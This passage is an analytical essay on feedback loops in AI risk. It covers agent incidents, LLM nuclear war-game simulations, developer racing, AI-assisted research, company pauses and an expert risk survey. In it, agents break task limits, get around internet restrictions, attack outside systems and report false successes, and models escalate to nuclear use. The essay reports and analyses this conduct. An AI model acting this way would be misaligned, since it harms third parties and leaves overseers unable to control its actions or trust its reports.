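The matplotlib case offers the best hint that an agent's behaviour changed what a person wanted. Shambaugh suspects that once the blog post had gone viral, the operator found his experiment too interesting to stop. If so, the agent's bad behaviour gave the operator a reason to keep it running, which would have allowed more bad behaviour. The operator's request that the agent act more professionally suggests otherwise. His messages and the earlier versions of the personality file could help settle the question. The evidence that the agent influenced him would be stronger if he had made the instructions bolder after the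 post drew attention, or started more agents of the same kind.

The best evidence of a feedback loop in the spying campaign would be a dated list of targets. Suppose that 5 of the 30 attacks succeeded and that each success led the operators to add three new targets. The loop gain would be 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, so each round of new targets would be half the size of the last. But the operators would also respond to false successes that Claude reported. If they believed 10 attacks had succeeded instead of 5, the gain would be 1, and the campaign could sustain itself until they checked. Investigators would also have to compare the list with those of similar groups that worked by hand, because spies may add targets when they receive new orders.

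People may change what they allow an AI system to do more readily than they change what they want. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had also been unclear whether models trained to behave well needed an explicit instruction not to deceive people. Uneventful tests could encourage this kind of trust, and a more capable model could then do more harm with the same access. This would become a feedback loop only if people then granted still more access because of the model's results. AISI instead responded by planning tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent while it works.

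### What companies choose to disclose

The companies that run the models hold most of the evidence and decide which cases to publish. Anthropic presented GTG-1002 as the first case of its kind, so readers can't assume it is typical. Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, and a catalogue of malware research lists 37 labels for groups or operations under that report. Even a list that long includes only what the company detected, and a group that switches between several companies' models may look unremarkable to each of them.

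Outside investigators depend on the same companies. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the training that had rewarded the model for breaking limits, or how OpenAI handled the incident. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly how the researchers worded the goal or what limits they set. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations that also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

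Early accounts can also be wrong about motives. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for answers to the test and might not have considered this cheating. The agents' written reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues described a month later, contradicts both points. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused a model's behaviour, but an investigator who sees only the victim's records has less evidence.

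Incident databases can add errors. *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that a British government lab developed the agent that Demir encountered. The lab, AISI, was testing the agent, but the model came from Anthropic. Someone who used such entries to count how often developers and users each contribute to harm would misclassify this case.

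The way incidents are detected could make feedback loops look more or less common than they are. Developers are more likely to detect an operation that keeps growing than a small one, because growth attracts attention. But a company that bans accounts at the first sign of an attack will rarely see what the operators would have tried next.

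## War games, developers' conduct and expert surveys

The people in these incidents could have stopped their agents without losing much, though some acted late. A government that fears a rival may believe that stopping is too risky, and so may a company racing to release a better model. If each side becomes less careful because the other has, a feedback loop could involve whole states or industries.

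### Fear and faster decisions

Suppose two hostile states each allow an hour to decide how to respond to a suspected attack. One starts using AI to assess warnings and cuts its hour by 10 minutes. Each state fears being slower than the other, so it cuts 8 minutes for every 10 its rival cuts. The loop gain is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the first state's cuts eventually add up to 10 ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about 28 minutes, leaving its leaders about half an hour. If each state cut 11 minutes for every 10, the gain would be 1.21, and the cuts would continue until nobody had time to check the software's advice. An agreement to leave people at least 30 minutes would limit the process, provided each state trusted the other to keep it.

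Some research supports parts of this loop. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less control over whether to carry it out. A state that wants rivals to believe its threats therefore has a reason to delegate. The paper also cites James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that keeps a crisis stable. But the experiments measured how people perceive such threats, and Johnson's argument is theoretical, so we can't tell from either how much one state's delegation leads another to delegate.

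### Nuclear crises between language models

Researchers have instead had language models play the leaders. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarizes their result by saying that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes milder wording, which says that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on the scenario.

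Payne's own simulation let models react to each other over many turns, so an escalating loop could develop. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, or 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

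In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the other's homeland.

| Highest level reached, as a share of the model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
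| Threat of strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each row includes the games that went further.

Nuclear actions rarely made the other side back down. Across 268 such actions, the opponent moved to a lower level only 25 per cent of the time, and only 18 per cent of the time after nuclear weapons were actually used. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all actions.

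This looks like a feedback loop with very little to slow it down, but the percentages don't show that one side's action caused the other's. A model that was losing might have escalated whatever its rival did. The outcome also depended heavily on which models were playing. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic threats in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

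GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. On the game's scale, the use of tactical nuclear weapons starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. A deadline in these games is the turn on which the result becomes final, and it doesn't give the model less time to think. The change is therefore better evidence about the effect of imminent defeat than about the danger of shorter decision times. Each deadline also belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

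The simulation also included accidents. A nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew it was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents that escalated a less extreme choice. Accidents gave the other side a false reason for alarm, and models sometimes took advantage of this. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its rival now thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to use that impression to secure its gains.

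### What the war games leave out

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, so a model that conceded something would usually have fallen further behind. A large enough lead won the game. Real leaders also have to consider how much damage their country would suffer even if it won. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, which may have encouraged the models to act that way.

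Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. He suggests that models may lack the fear that held back Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But he points out that the record of human restraint covers only about 80 years, and that the taboo on nuclear weapons might break under pressures no leader has yet faced.

Other games or prompts might produce different results. Payne ran all his games in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* raises the question of whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, could make a model more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

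The larger gap is between what a model chooses in a war game and what a government would do. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so their influence would come mainly through advice. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's study gave more weight to answers they believed came from AI, but they were only judging faces. Officials might rely on AI less because they have colleagues to consult and careers to lose, or more if they are exhausted and short of time.

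A better test would put officials on both sides of a war game and give some of them an AI adviser that leaned towards escalation. Researchers could then measure how often the officials followed its advice, how the other team reacted, and whether that reaction made the first team hand over more decisions to the AI. Simulations of leaders can't measure any of these, so a high rate of escalation in them is weak evidence about the loop gain between governments.

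### Revenue, rivals and investment

Competition between AI developers is easier to observe. A better model attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for more computing power, which helps produce the next model. Rivals have to keep up or lose customers and investors.

The leading developers' models are closely matched. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 25-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer about 54 per cent of the time. A developer that delayed a release by a few months could easily fall behind. However, the report finds that such close scores shift competition towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. Competition over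 reliability could reward some kinds of caution.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year. But investors still fund most of these companies' spending, so much of the loop depends on what people expect AI to earn. Those expectations can rise faster than revenue, and they can also collapse.

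### AI that helps to build AI

Developers now use their models to build the next ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure. Claude also writes most of the company's code, with reported shares of 80 per cent (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) and over 90 per cent (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*).

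Writing more code doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Both outlets report that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If a project takes 60 hours of writing code and 40 hours of reviewing it, AI that wrote all the code instantly would make the project only 2.5 times as fast, because the review would still take 40 hours. The delay also gives people a chance to catch mistakes, but a company under pressure has a reason to let AI do the reviewing too. If good results persuaded it to do so, the feedback loop would lose some of its damping.

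Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI research could already sustain its own acceleration. By this they mean that capabilities would grow faster and faster even if developers added no more staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

Algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, and research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, by about 7 points. For AI to sustain this pace without outside help, those 7 points would have to triple research effort again, so each point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

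The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, 7 points would not quite double research effort, and the loop gain would be about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

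An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, each of those would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold and all of it came in the last 8 points, the figure would be 9 per cent again. The conclusion is reasonable given the poor data, but better data from the companies could overturn it.

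It also leaves out the revenue loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the research loop, so the two together could exceed 1 even if neither did alone. With a research loop of 0.56, the revenue loop would need to contribute 0.44 for the total to reach 1. They haven't yet estimated the revenue loop, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

Several things could limit the gain. Researchers need computing power for experiments, which used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The easiest improvements may run out, or models may need data that nobody has collected. AI could also speed up only the work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, so that progress stalls once it depends on something else. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

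Their calculation is about capability, not harm. Faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards, but they didn't test whether developers become less careful as progress speeds up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the relevant comparison, between what AI systems can do and how well people can control them. If control improves as fast as capability, faster progress needn't make AI more dangerous.

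### Pauses and the pressure against them

In the summer of 2026, developers slowed some of this work themselves. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

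OpenAI went further in September. After an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, the company paused training, testing and other use of tools by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

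These decisions are examples of damping, because bad behaviour by AI led people to allow it less. They are also evidence that competition does not always override caution, since OpenAI gave up a release that its rivals would have had to respond to. But a pause lowers the gain only if the company uses the time to improve its safeguards or becomes more cautious afterwards. OpenAI has promised to resume training only when it is confident in additional safeguards. Both companies acted after their agents had attacked outside systems, so this kind of damping may not work against harms that nobody notices.

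A company that pauses alone also slows only its own part of the industry. If one of four equal competitors stops, total progress falls by a quarter at most, and by less if its customers and investors move to the others. Anthropic has therefore called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide that countries and companies could verify, The Next Web reports. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, but even if evaluators discover a danger, someone still has to decide to slow down.

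Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. When four companies have almost equal models, none is likely to have such a lead. The policy therefore removes damping when competition is strongest, although Anthropic's pauses in the summer show that it can still choose to do more than its policy requires.

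The American government has not provided the missing coordination. At the end of September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Local opposition has done more to limit the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition can slow AI development even when opponents aren't thinking about AI safety, but it doesn't make the remaining projects safer.

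### What 272 experts expect

Expert surveys are one way to study risks that no experiment can reproduce. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

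The experts considered 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository but rated severity only for those they knew well. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that nobody would take further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make practical, affordable efforts.

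The five risks rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information. Their average scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a 5-point scale, so their order means little. Four of the five are directly relevant to feedback loops between states or developers.

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe, no further measures | With practical measures |
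|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics, the risk that racing leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, fell by more than half, while power centralisation fell much less. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to benefit from it, which creates "self-reinforcing dynamics" that technical measures can't easily reverse. Taken at face value, these results suggest that experts think it is easier to curb a race than to undo a concentration of power. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the practical measures vague, so some experts may have imagined an international treaty and others a few new safety tests.

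The probabilities are also likely to be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and they rated the risks they had chosen to specialise in. Specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme events than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In a 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. The experts in the Delphi study also saw one another's answers, so their final ratings aren't 272 independent judgements.

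The study is most useful here for the reasons the experts gave. They repeatedly cited race pressure and the advantage of moving first as causes of the most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues explain that those pressures are hard to resist because a developer that slows down bears the disadvantages itself, while everyone shares the benefits. The experts gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing AI risks, but considered users and the public the most vulnerable. The harm a developer causes therefore affects the developer only weakly, unless laws or lawsuits strengthen that effect.

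The experts rated each risk separately, so their answers can't show how strongly one risk would increase another. Experts in a future survey could estimate the risk from weapons twice, once assuming an intense race between states and once assuming an agreement to slow down. The difference would show how much they think the race affects that risk, though it would still be an opinion about the feedback's strength rather than a measurement.

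Readers also cannot combine the separate ratings into an overall chance of catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if no further measures are taken. If each of the 18 had exactly that chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because the outcomes are probably correlated. A single race could cause several catastrophes together, which would make the chance of at least one lower than 85 per cent but the chance of several higher.
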